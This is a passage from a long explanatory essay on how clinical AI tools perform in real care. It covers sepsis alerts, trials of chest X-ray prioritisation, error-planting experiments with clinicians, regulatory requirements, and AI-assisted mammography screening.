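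*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) covers the first six months. The review *Exploring the Potentials of Artificial Intelligence in Sepsis Management* reports that on an average day 14 patients met the criteria for sepsis and another 7 were at high risk. One nurse can manage a list of that length.

The telephone calls were harder than the plan allowed for. Madeleine Clare Elish, a co-author of the Duke paper, and Elizabeth Anne Watkins studied them in *Repairing Innovation* (2020). A nurse had to ring a doctor in another department about a patient she had not examined, because of a score that neither of them could explain. The nurses learned to read the patient's record before calling, to pick a moment when the doctor could talk, and to discuss the score without seeming to question the doctor's judgement.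 Elish and Watkins call this repair work, because the nurses had to mend relations with doctors that the tool had disrupted. Much of this work was unplanned, and the model's accuracy figures do not measure it, so a hospital that copied the software without the nurses would be copying only part of what Duke had.

Sepsis Watch's effect on patients is less clear. The review credits it with better compliance with treatment standards, but the figures it gives (62% of patients receiving antibiotics within three hours, for instance) date from before the launch. Researchers have since tested the model on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments at Summa Health, a community health system. This kind of test measures how well the software identifies patients in a different population, but it doesn't show whether Summa's nurses would make the calls or its doctors would listen.

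Some evidence suggests that the call itself matters. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, compared two emergency departments before and after they introduced a different sepsis model. Deaths from sepsis in hospital fell by 1.9 percentage points, and patients received antibiotics sooner in the cases (about 55%) where the nurse reported telling the doctor of her concern. But other things may have changed between the two periods, and nurses may have been quicker to speak up about patients who were obviously ill and would have been treated promptly anyway.

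The most rigorous test of the same idea is LungIMPACT, a randomised trial of 93,326 chest X-rays at five NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) report it in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. The AI marked up every image. On randomly chosen days it also moved suspicious images to the front of the queue for reporting.

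| Median time from X-ray to | AI sets the queue | Usual queue |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days |

Only the difference in reporting time was statistically significant. The AI saved about half a day on a six-week pathway, and the rest did not speed up. National guidance calls for a CT scan within 72 hours of a suspicious X-ray, but only 477 patients in the trial had one that soon. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London trust that led the study. He was referring to telling the patient, booking the scan, finding a clinic slot and holding the specialists' meeting.

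An earlier trial by some of the same researchers changed those later steps. In *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious results for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the size of the effect is uncertain. This reorganisation also worked without any AI, which raises the question of what the tool would add.

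The LungIMPACT team could have required the same quick response on the days when AI set the queue, but chose not to because they could not then have told how much of any gain came from the AI. They now recommend that such services leave out the queue-setting function unless hospitals also arrange the steps that follow a flag.

One way to reorganise work around a diagnostic tool is to decide in advance who acts on each result. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences* describes a clinic in Singapore that did this when it introduced a chest X-ray tool in January 2025. If the AI marks an image as normal, the patient's own doctor can review it and act before the radiologist reports the next day. Images marked abnormal go to a radiologist the same day. Doctors can override either route.

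### Getting the tool into the hospital

A hospital has to buy the tool, connect it and train people to use it before any of these losses can occur. In 2023 NHS England launched a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 of the country's 124 acute trusts through 12 regional imaging networks. Ramsay and colleagues followed ten of the networks between March and September 2024. They carried out 51 interviews, observed 57 meetings and training sessions, and read 166 documents.

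The programme expected signed contracts by November 2023 and tools in clinical use from December. In the three networks that the researchers studied most closely, the contracts came in March, May and September 2024. Tools were in use at 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025.

Contracting was slow partly because the networks had no power to sign on behalf of their trusts. In some networks one trust took the lead, while in others each trust signed separately. Losing bidders questioned the decisions and sometimes threatened or brought legal challenges, which several network staff had never faced before. Selection panel members were not always confident they could tell a good bid from a poor one, and some received so much technical paperwork that they worried about missing something important.

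Integration meant connecting the AI to the systems that store images and manage radiologists' worklists. Trusts in the same network often had different systems, so teams had to repeat the work at each trust. They also had to repeat the data-protection and patient-safety paperwork, because trusts used their own forms and often would not accept anyone else's. Some approval committees met only occasionally. Sites with a dedicated project manager handled all this more easily. At other sites, clinicians and network staff did it alongside their other duties.

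Training usually went to a few "super users", who then taught their colleagues. The main lesson was that the radiologist or radiographer should finish reading the image before looking at the AI's result. One trust found it could not stop untrained staff from opening the results, because its diagnostic system did not control access person by person. It settled for a register of trained staff, which it recognised would be hard to maintain in an emergency department with many changing staff. Senior clinicians also asked who would be accountable if the AI contributed to a missed diagnosis, which the training did not address.

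The programme brought in AI to relieve pressure on staff, but that pressure also contributed to the delay. The programme reached hospitals during a busy winter, and the staff it was meant to help had to install it. This is a general problem for the implementation view, because reorganising work takes time from staff who already have too little.

Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (2026), an interview with the researchers, describes results from the second phase of the evaluation, which came out in March 2026. Staff valued the tools as a second pair of eyes. Where the researchers could measure it, the AI had prioritised about 90% of the images that were highly suspicious for cancer, and these were more likely than others to have a report within 24 hours. But the number of patients followed up rose at some trusts and fell at others, and the researchers could not explain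 why. Results were better where CT scanning was not already overloaded, which fits the LungIMPACT finding. Overall costs fell slightly compared with the period just before the tools were introduced, and the gain in patients' health was negligible. Many trusts lacked the data to monitor whether the tools were working. One had to stop using its tool when the supplier went bankrupt.

Three months later the government announced £20 million to extend AI chest X-ray tools to every trust in England by 2029 (Digital Health, *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS*, 2026). Trusts that were not in the first programme will face the same contracts, connections and forms unless the NHS standardises them first.

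### Would the users have seen it coming?

Participatory designers reply that the people who worked there already knew about many of these problems. Beede herself draws this lesson from Thailand, and argues that developers should involve users early and test prototypes with them throughout. Guhan, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Developer Insights into Designing AI-Based Computer Perception Tools*, interviewed 20 developers of software that looks for signs of mental or neurological illness in people's faces, gestures and behaviour. The developers also said that clinicians must help design such tools if they are to fit the working day. One starts each project by spending an hour or two asking who will use the tool, how they will reach it and where it will fit in their work.

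Another developer, however, said that doctors tend to ask for very high accuracy and then adopt whatever saves them time. If that is common, people in a design session may sincerely misjudge what will matter to them later.

The cases differ in how much early involvement could have revealed.

| Case | Users could probably have warned of | They probably could not have known |
|---|---|---|
| Thai eye screening | Dim rooms, slow internet, the cost of a second trip | How many images the model would reject |
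| First Epic model | A definition of sepsis that is little use at the bedside | The model's accuracy at each hospital |
| Sepsis Watch | Awkward calls from nurses to doctors | How much effort the calls would take |
| NHS chest imaging | Different systems and forms, worries about blame | Legal challenges, a supplier's bankruptcy |

The participatory reply is strongest for Thailand. Nurses could have told Google about the lighting and the internet connection, and patients could have told it about the bus fare. Talking to them would not have revealed the rejection rate, but a developer who knew about the dim rooms would have had good reason to test the model on a few hundred of the clinics' own photographs before launch.

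The case for designing with users is weakest for the first Epic sepsis model. A sepsis nurse might have objected to billing codes, and a doctor to the use of antibiotic orders as a predictor. But no workshop could have shown that the model's AUC was 0.63. That took a local test on thousands of stays, and users at one hospital could not have known how the model would perform at another.

Sepsis Watch is harder to judge because Duke involved clinicians from the start in designing both the software and the work around it, yet the nurses' repair work still came as a surprise. Rehearsing the calls with real doctors might have exposed the awkwardness sooner, and a planning group with more bedside nurses and fewer managers might have foreseen it. However, the nurses developed their skill at the calls through practice on the job.

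NHS staff knew that their forms and systems differed, but they could not change them without decisions by trust boards and national officials. Ramsay and colleagues think that earlier and continuing engagement might have eased clinicians' worries about accountability. However, it would not have given the networks the power to sign contracts.

LungIMPACT shows that insiders can be wrong about where the bottleneck is. Its investigators included radiographers, radiologists and chest physicians from the hospitals involved, and they had already halved the time to diagnosis in a smaller trial under similar pressures. They expected faster reporting to lead to faster diagnosis, but across more than 93,000 X-rays it did not.

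## The case for testing clinicians with the tool when it is wrong

The LungIMPACT investigators misjudged where their own pathway was slow, and clinicians can similarly misjudge how they behave with a tool. Human-factors researchers, who study how people perform with the equipment they use, therefore give little weight to whether users like a diagnostic tool. They want to measure how the clinician and the tool perform together, especially when the tool's advice is wrong, because neither validation nor a satisfaction survey shows how many of the tool's errors a clinician would catch.

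Two studies in the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* illustrate the difference between clinicians liking a tool and performing better with it. Both tested overlays that mark the parts of an image that most influenced the model. In one, 97 clinicians rated the overlays highly for trust and understandability. In the other, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%, and adding an overlay raised it to 88.5%, a further gain that was not statistically significant. The studies are only loosely comparable because they involved different clinicians and overlays, but a developer who had run only the survey would have had no reason to doubt that the overlays helped.

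### How an error-planting test works

Researchers start with cases whose diagnosis is settled and choose the advice for each one, making some of it wrong on purpose. They then randomly assign clinicians to work with or without the advice, or with different versions of it, and compare the accuracy of their answers.

*Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* describes a simple test of this kind at Dokkyo Medical University in Japan. Twenty-two doctors read 16 written cases based on real patients, and half of the doctors also received an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses. The correct diagnosis was on the list in eight cases and missing in the other eight, so the researchers could measure help and harm separately.

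A test that gives clinicians only correct advice can't show whether they would reject wrong advice, because a clinician who accepts everything gets a perfect score. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only correct advice to keep the study short, and acknowledges that wrong advice could have impaired performance.

The planted errors should also resemble the ones the tool makes. A hospital could find these by running the tool silently on its own patients, as Tuttle and colleagues did with the Epic sepsis model, and collecting the cases the tool got wrong.

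### The Michigan experiment

The best-known test of this kind is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, which Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants across 13 US states. Each reviewed nine cases online of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer keep the blood's oxygen or carbon dioxide at safe levels. The clinicians used the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray to judge separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term narrowing of the airways.

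The first two cases came without AI and gave a baseline. The next six came with a score from 0 to 100 for each illness, and the ninth with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a normal model, which the team had trained to be reasonably accurate. In the other three, the team made the score for one illness systematically wrong. A copy of the study's registration on Syfrah lists the three biases, of which each clinician met one:

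- a high score for heart failure in every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more
- a high score for pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over
- a high score for COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray

The scores for the other two illnesses stayed normal, and the researchers did not tell participants which cases had biased advice. Real models can learn similar shortcuts. If doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women, for example, a model trained on their records may treat being female as a sign of low risk.

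The team also tested whether explanations would protect clinicians from the biased models' errors. It randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map over the X-ray whenever a score exceeded 50, and 231 to see the scores alone. The biased models' heat maps highlighted features unrelated to the illness, such as body fat or bone density, which indicates age. The Hospitalist reports the results as changes in percentage points from a baseline accuracy of 73%.

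| | Scores alone | Scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Normal model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

Without heat maps, biased advice lowered clinicians' accuracy by almost four times as much as normal advice raised it. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing illnesses that patients didn't have. Jabbour had expected the heat maps to help clinicians notice that the model was relying on the wrong part of the image, but the maps did not significantly reduce the harm. In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, she suggests that this is because clinicians have to understand what an explanation means before it can help them. Radiologists might have read the maps better than these hospital clinicians did.

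The experiment was a web survey, and its participants were younger than average. It randomised the heat maps and the type of bias, but all participants completed the cases without AI before those with it, so tiredness could explain some of the drop from the baseline. Tiredness does not easily explain why accuracy rose with the normal model and fell with the biased one, because each clinician saw both models in the same run of six cases.

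### How accurate does the tool have to be?

Gains and losses like these determine how often a tool must be right to help on balance. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *g* the points of accuracy that right advice adds, and *l* the points that wrong advice subtracts.

average change in accuracy = *p* × *g* − (1 − *p*) × *l*

The change is positive when *p* × (*g* + *l*) is greater than *l*, so the tool helps only if

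*p* > *l* ÷ (*g* + *l*)

If the Michigan team's normal model counts as right advice and its biased model as wrong advice, the break-even point is about 80% without heat maps (11.3 ÷ 14.2) and about 67% with them (9.1 ÷ 13.5).

| Share of cases with right advice | Change, scores alone | Change, scores and heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | +2.2 | +3.7 |
| 80% | +0.1 | +1.7 |
| 65% | −2.1 | −0.3 |

Much of the gap between the columns may be due to chance, so it is weak evidence that heat maps let hospitals use less accurate tools. The inputs are also approximate. The normal model made some mistakes, and a biased score was sometimes right by luck, since some patients over 80 do have pneumonia.

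Wrong advice does so much harm partly because clinicians are usually right without help. A clinician who is right on 73 judgements in 100 has 27 that good advice could correct and 73 that bad advice could spoil. If she gives way to the advice equally often in both situations, the tool must be right 73% of the time, as often as she is, to break even. A less accurate tool can help her only if she gives way more readily when it is right. The 80% figure suggests that clinicians who saw scores alone gave way slightly more readily when the tool was wrong. The dermatologists in the online skin-lesion study did the same.

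The rule makes some strong assumptions. It takes *g* and *l* as fixed, although clinicians who have learned to expect good advice will probably follow more advice, good or bad, which changes both numbers. It also weights every mistake equally, so missing a pneumonia counts as much as treating one that isn't there.

An average can also hide harm to one group. Suppose a tool is right for 95% of patients under 80 but only 60% of those 80 or older, who make up a fifth of the total. It is then right in 88% of cases. By the figures without heat maps, it raises clinicians' accuracy by 1.2 points overall but lowers it by 2.8 points for the older patients. A hospital should therefore check the break-even point for each group of patients in which the tool might perform differently.

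### What changes after months of use

The Michigan clinicians saw AI advice on six cases, but a clinician using a tool at work might see it on thousands and learn its tendencies. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithms that assist human decisions, 149 of them in medicine. Only 51 took any account of how users' behaviour changes with experience.

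Wang and Baiocchi separate four effects. They are easiest to see with invented figures for a clinician's accuracy on the same day under four different histories.

| Earlier cases | Today's case | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | Without the tool | 73% |
| Without the tool | With the tool | 77% |
| With the tool | With the tool | 72% |
| With the tool | Without the tool | 70% |

The immediate effect of the tool is +4 points (77 − 73). The habituation effect, which comes from having used the tool before, is −5 points (72 − 77). Together they give a global effect of −1 point (72 − 73), which is what a hospital gets when it uses the tool all the time. The skilling effect is −3 points (70 − 73), because the clinician now does worse without the tool than if she had never used it. This loss of a clinician's own ability after a period of working with a tool is called deskilling. A one-off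 test would measure only the 4-point gain, so a hospital relying on it could adopt a tool that does slight harm in regular use.

If a tool harms decisions at first and helps later, Wang and Baiocchi suggest realistic training before clinicians use it on patients, or an interface that is easier to learn. If the benefit fades, clinicians may be following the tool too readily or may have begun to ignore it. The figures alone don't show which is happening, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend follow-up interviews.

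The proposed "stepped double wedge" trial would measure all four effects. Some clinicians always have the tool and some never do. Others start using it on staggered dates, as in an ordinary stepped-wedge trial, and a fourth group stops on staggered dates, which the ordinary design does not include. On any given day, researchers can compare clinicians who have just started, long-term users, those who have just stopped and those who have never used the tool.

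Many trials instead randomise, patient by patient, whether the clinician sees the advice. This can give a misleading result even in a long trial. If the software shows advice for half the patients, the clinician gets only about half the exposure she would in normal use. If she becomes more inclined to agree with the tool as her exposure grows, the trial will underestimate how often she would agree with it in normal use.

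The double wedge needs more clinicians for the same precision, and Wang and Baiocchi accept that in a small trial it may be better to give each clinician the tool either throughout or not at all. They also assume that the tool stays the same during the trial, which is unrealistic for an LLM that its maker updates every few months. Planting errors in real care for months would be unethical, so a long trial has to rely on the errors the tool makes by itself, which will be few if the tool is good.

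### Written cases and busy wards

Critics object that clinicians reading cases on a screen have no patients waiting, no patient to re-examine and no colleague to ask. Nurses gave doctors Sepsis Watch's scores by telephone, for example, and a web survey can't reproduce those conversations. A survey could understate the effect of wrong advice, because a hurried doctor may accept advice she would have questioned at home. It could also overstate the effect, because a bedside nurse may catch an error that a doctor working alone would miss.

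One reply is that researchers can build some of these conditions into the test. The Dokkyo doctors had two minutes per case, according to *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* describes a fuller simulation. Doctors examined a mannequin in a mock intensive care unit and reviewed the data for six patients with sepsis. A researcher playing the bedside nurse then asked each doctor to prescribe fluids and blood-pressure drugs for the next hour. The AI's recommendations were safe in some cases and unsafe in others, and doctors who piloted the cases agreed with those ratings 93% of the time. The simulation is still far from a full ward at night, but it includes a physical examination and a colleague asking for a decision.

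Some researchers simulate the clinicians as well. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) uses software psychologists that accept, change or defer an AI's assessment of depression and trauma, and ran them 480,000 times on data from 276 interviews. Adding a confirmation step raised acceptance of the AI's advice by 23%, which does not show that diagnosis improved. Simulation can find a faulty screen without taking up clinicians' time. It is much weaker as evidence about behaviour, because the programmers set the probability that each psychologist accepts the advice, and one of their rules turns an unlikely override into an acceptance.

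Deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice about real patients would endanger those patients, so researchers have to use simulated cases to see how clinicians handle a tool's errors under controlled conditions. Written cases remain in use for this reason and because they are cheap. UCSF, for example, lists a randomised study of whether showing the uncertainty in a model's output improves diagnosis. But no test of this sort would have predicted the LungIMPACT result, where the delay came after the diagnostic decision.

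### What regulators require

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Makers must manage the risk that people will misuse a device, and FDA looks for evidence on "critical tasks", which could cause serious harm if a user did them wrongly or not at all. Emergo by UL, a consultancy, notes that FDA still expects validation tests with representative users from each distinct group. Guidance that FDA issued in May 2026 and has applied since August 1 sets out how much of this evidence a maker should submit. *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026) explains the guidance's three categories.

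| Category | When it applies | What the maker submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modified device with no change to its interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling | A conclusion and short summary |
| 2 | No critical tasks are new or affected, or the interface is simple and existing safeguards are adequate | The summary, a description of users and interface, known problems, and reasons for not submitting test data |
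| 3 | Critical tasks are new or affected, and the interface is complex, has a history of errors or carries new risks | A full report with validation tests on users |

FDA's own example of category 1 is a program that detects lesions in the gut, whose maker changes the detection algorithm but not the screen. The maker submits no new test data on users. This makes sense if the risk comes from confusing buttons. But the new algorithm may miss different lesions from the old one, and doctors who have learned where the old version tended to fail will be watching for the wrong mistakes. (FDA Law Blog's *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* (2026) notes that FDA recommends makers keep their human-factors information even when they don't submit it.)

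FDA's January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, deals with AI more directly and has an appendix on evaluating usability. Henry and Forton (2026) discuss its recommendations in terms of the "human-AI team".

Some clinical decision support is exempt from device regulation altogether. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reproduces the current guidance, from January 29, 2026, which explains four conditions that software must meet:

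1. It does not analyse medical images or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works from ordinary medical information about the patient or from sources such as guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

AI that reads mammograms fails the first condition, so it is a device. Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth because FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. A sepsis alert would therefore probably be a device too. An LLM that suggests diagnoses from symptoms and test results could be exempt. FDA says only that some developers "may need to perform usability testing" to find out whether their software meets the fourth condition.

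FDA bases the fourth condition partly on automation bias, which it says includes failing to act because the software gave no prompt. The law firm Cooley objects in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) that the only evidence FDA cites for this is a 2004 article from an aeronautics institute. The Michigan experiment would have been more relevant, but it also casts doubt on the exemption, which assumes that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is bad. This evidence is indirect, because the experiment used heat maps on X-rays, which are harder to interpret than a written list of reasons.

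In the European Union, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system should be able to understand its limits, disregard or override its output, and stop it. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. The article doesn't prescribe an experiment to show that they can do any of this, and awareness of a bias may not be enough to prevent it.

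The EU's medical device regulation, which is separate from its AI Act, does not require human oversight, according to Hogan Lovells' *The concept of human oversight over AI in medical devices*. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed taking AI medical devices largely out of the AI Act, which might have left them without a human oversight requirement. Parliament and the Council did not adopt that proposal in their May 2026 agreement, so the devices remain high-risk under the Act. However, the law firm Taylor Wessing reports that the Act's requirements for them do not apply until August 2, 2028.

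DECIDE-AI, a checklist published by an international group of experts in 2022, sets out what researchers should report when they first test AI decision support on a small scale with real patients, after validation and before a large trial. It covers how often users agreed with the tool, why they departed from its advice, what errors occurred, how usable the tool was, and how users' performance changed as they learned. Because it governs only reporting, a team can follow it without ever examining how clinicians handle wrong advice.

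## The case for giving AI and clinicians separate tasks

Tests such as the Michigan experiment are designed on the assumption that a clinician and a tool will judge the same case together. Some researchers doubt that they should. If clinicians are bad at combining their judgement with a model's, a hospital may do better to divide the cases, or the steps within a case, between clinicians and the model, so that clinicians don't have to decide each time how far to trust its advice.

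The best-known advocates of this view are Pranav Rajpurkar, who studies medical AI at Harvard, and Eric Topol, a physician-scientist at Scripps Research. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their proposal. "Radiologists don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves," Rajpurkar says there. He and Topol suggest three arrangements:

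- AI first: the AI prepares the case, for instance by gathering the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
- Doctor first: the radiologist reads the images, and the AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
- Case allocation: the AI handles some cases alone, radiologists handle others alone, and the two work together on the rest.

A hospital could switch between these arrangements, for example by having the AI go first on overnight chest X-rays and the doctor go first when teaching trainees. Only case allocation lets the AI settle a diagnosis without a doctor, and it still leaves some cases for them to share. Rajpurkar and Topol want hospitals to pilot the arrangements and publish the results.

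### Why a better model did not help radiologists

Much of the evidence for this view comes from an experiment that Rajpurkar ran with three economists, reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026). In the experiment, 227 radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. They saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's probabilities for each illness, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. An answer counted as accurate if it agreed with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

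The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their own estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that an illness was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Giving radiologists the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve their average accuracy.

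Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs:

log(final odds) = *b* × (evidence from the AI) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

An ideal reasoner gives full weight to her own reading and to the part of the AI's evidence that is new to her (*b* = *d* = 1). The radiologists instead gave the AI less weight than their own reading (*b* was smaller than *d*). They also treated it as an independent second opinion, although both readings came from the same X-ray.

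Some invented figures show how the errors combine. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the odds of pneumonia at 2 to 1 (67%). The AI's score, taken by itself, would triple the odds. But the AI is mostly responding to the same shadow, so its score should raise her odds only slightly, to 2.4 to 1 (71%). If she treats the score as independent evidence, she gets 6 to 1 (86%). If she treats it as independent but gives it half weight, she gets about 3.5 to 1 (78%), which is still too high even though she has underweighted the AI.

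Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's score and the cost of a radiologist's time. If missing an illness costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide up to 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. The researchers conclude that radiologists should mainly work "next to as opposed to with AI".

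The radiologists had seen only 50 example cases with the AI's output before they started. Agarwal and colleagues accept that training or longer experience might correct the errors, and calculate that, if it did, many more cases should go to a radiologist with AI. They also leave open whether the result applies to generative AI. Less specialised clinicians may also gain more from AI help, as the hospital clinicians did from the normal model in the Michigan experiment.

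### The older software that marked every mammogram

In breast screening, radiologists and software have long judged the same images. Computer-aided detection, an earlier generation of software, marked suspicious spots on mammograms for the radiologist to consider. The FDA approved it in 1998, and its use spread after Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, began paying for it in 2001. AuntMinnie's *CAD ineffective for detecting more breast cancer, study shows* reports that it came to be used on a large majority of US screening mammograms, at a direct cost to Medicare of more than $30 million a year. A 2007 comparison of 43 facilities, seven of which used the software, found that radiologists read mammograms less accurately with it and detected no more invasive cancers.

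Lehman, Wellman, Buist and colleagues (2015) reached a similar conclusion in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, using a much larger sample of 495,818 mammograms read with the software and 129,807 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and specificity was almost identical. Among radiologists who worked both ways, sensitivity was significantly lower with the software. Only about five women in 1,000 had cancer, so nearly all the software's marks must have fallen on healthy breasts, and radiologists had good reason to discount them.

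The same kind of software did better when it was used for a different task. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography*, a randomised trial, found that one radiologist with the software performed about as well as two without it, and concluded that this arrangement could be an alternative to double reading. The trial used the software in place of a second reading, whereas American radiologists had mostly added it to a single reading. This suggests that the benefit depended on whose work the software replaced, though it doesn't show that the software's marks improved anyone's judgement.

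### How MASAI divides the reading

European screening programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, so specialists in short supply spend most of their time on scans that show nothing. The Swedish trial of nearly 106,000 women that Gommers and colleagues reported is called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*, set out its procedure:

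1. The software scores each scan from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of scans at each score.
2. One radiologist reads a scan that scores 9 or below, and two read a scan that scores 10.
3. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marks suspicious spots. The marks stay hidden until the radiologist has finished her own reading.
4. The riskiest 1% of scans carry an extra flag. Radiologists have instructions to recall these women (call them back for more tests) unless the finding is an obvious false alarm.
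5. If the software fails, as it did for 342 scans, two radiologists read the scan as before.

The trial randomly assigned women to this procedure or to ordinary double reading. Radiologists found 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, from groups of almost equal size. With AI, they recalled 772 women who turned out not to have cancer, compared with 765 under double reading, and did 44% fewer readings.

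Those results left open whether the extra cancers mattered. A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. After two years of follow-up there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Gommers and colleagues put the ratio of the AI group's rate to the other group's at 0.88, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.18. The trial showed, as it had set out to, that the AI procedure was no more than 20% worse, but it did not prove a reduction in interval cancers.

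The sensitivity figures (80.5% and 73.8%) come from the same counts:

sensitivity = cancers found at screening ÷ (cancers found at screening + interval cancers)

Sensitivity was 338 ÷ (338 + 82), or 80.5%, with AI and 262 ÷ (262 + 93), or 73.8%, without it. Most of the improvement comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the remaining 65 or so extra cancers may be ones that double reading would have found at the next round. Others may never have caused harm, so finding them would have led to unnecessary treatment. Chance may also explain part of the difference. The next screening round should help settle this.

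MASAI is only a partial test of separate tasks. The AI decided how many people read each scan, but it also gave the radiologist its score in advance and its marks at the end, and the trial can't show how much of the gain came from each. Sixteen radiologists, nearly all with more than five years' experience, read the scans, and all the images came from one make of machine.

### How PRAIM divides the reading

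The German study PRAIM had more variety, with 119 radiologists, 12 screening sites and machines from five manufacturers. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on its 461,818 women. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

The software uses two thresholds. It tags the least suspicious scans, somewhat over half, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. It applies a "safety net" to the 1.5% or so it rates most suspicious. The radiologist first reads these scans without help, and if she judges one clear, an alert marks the suspicious area and prompts her to reconsider. The software shows no prediction for the remaining 40% or so. This fits Agarwal and colleagues' finding that predictions did harm when the AI was uncertain, because PRAIM's radiologists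 never saw the software's uncertain predictions.

In the group read with AI, the safety net showed 2,233 alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them and recalled 541 women, of whom 204 had cancer. That is about one cancer for every 11 alerts, a far higher yield than that of the sepsis alerts when counted hour by hour. No one yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were right.

Radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the AI viewer, which made it harder to compare results with and without AI. At first the viewer could not enlarge all four images at once, and meetings to discuss doubtful scans went more smoothly when everyone had used the same program. Some radiologists quickly cleared the list of "normal" scans in the AI viewer and read the rest in their usual software, so suspicious scans were concentrated in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for this statistically,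 which changed the detection rates from 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 6.0 without to 6.7 and 5.7. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on the adjustment.

| AI group v usual reading | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Randomised | Radiologists chose when to use AI |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 v 5.0 | 6.7 v 5.7 |
| Recalled without cancer, per 1,000 | 14.6 v 14.5 | 30.7 v 32.6 |
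| Reading workload | 44% fewer readings | 57% fewer, if nobody read "normal" scans |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 | 1.55 v 1.76 | Planned after 2–3 years |

The 57% in the table is hypothetical because PRAIM's radiologists still read the scans tagged "normal". They spent a median of 16 seconds on each, compared with 30 on untagged scans. Eisemann and colleagues acknowledge that the tag may work partly through automation bias, by making radiologists less likely to recall a healthy woman. Radiologists recalled 1,905 women whose scans were tagged "normal" and found 20 cancers among them. When the researchers recalculated the results as if nobody had read the tagged scans, cancer detection was 16.7% higher than with usual reading and recalls were 15% lower.

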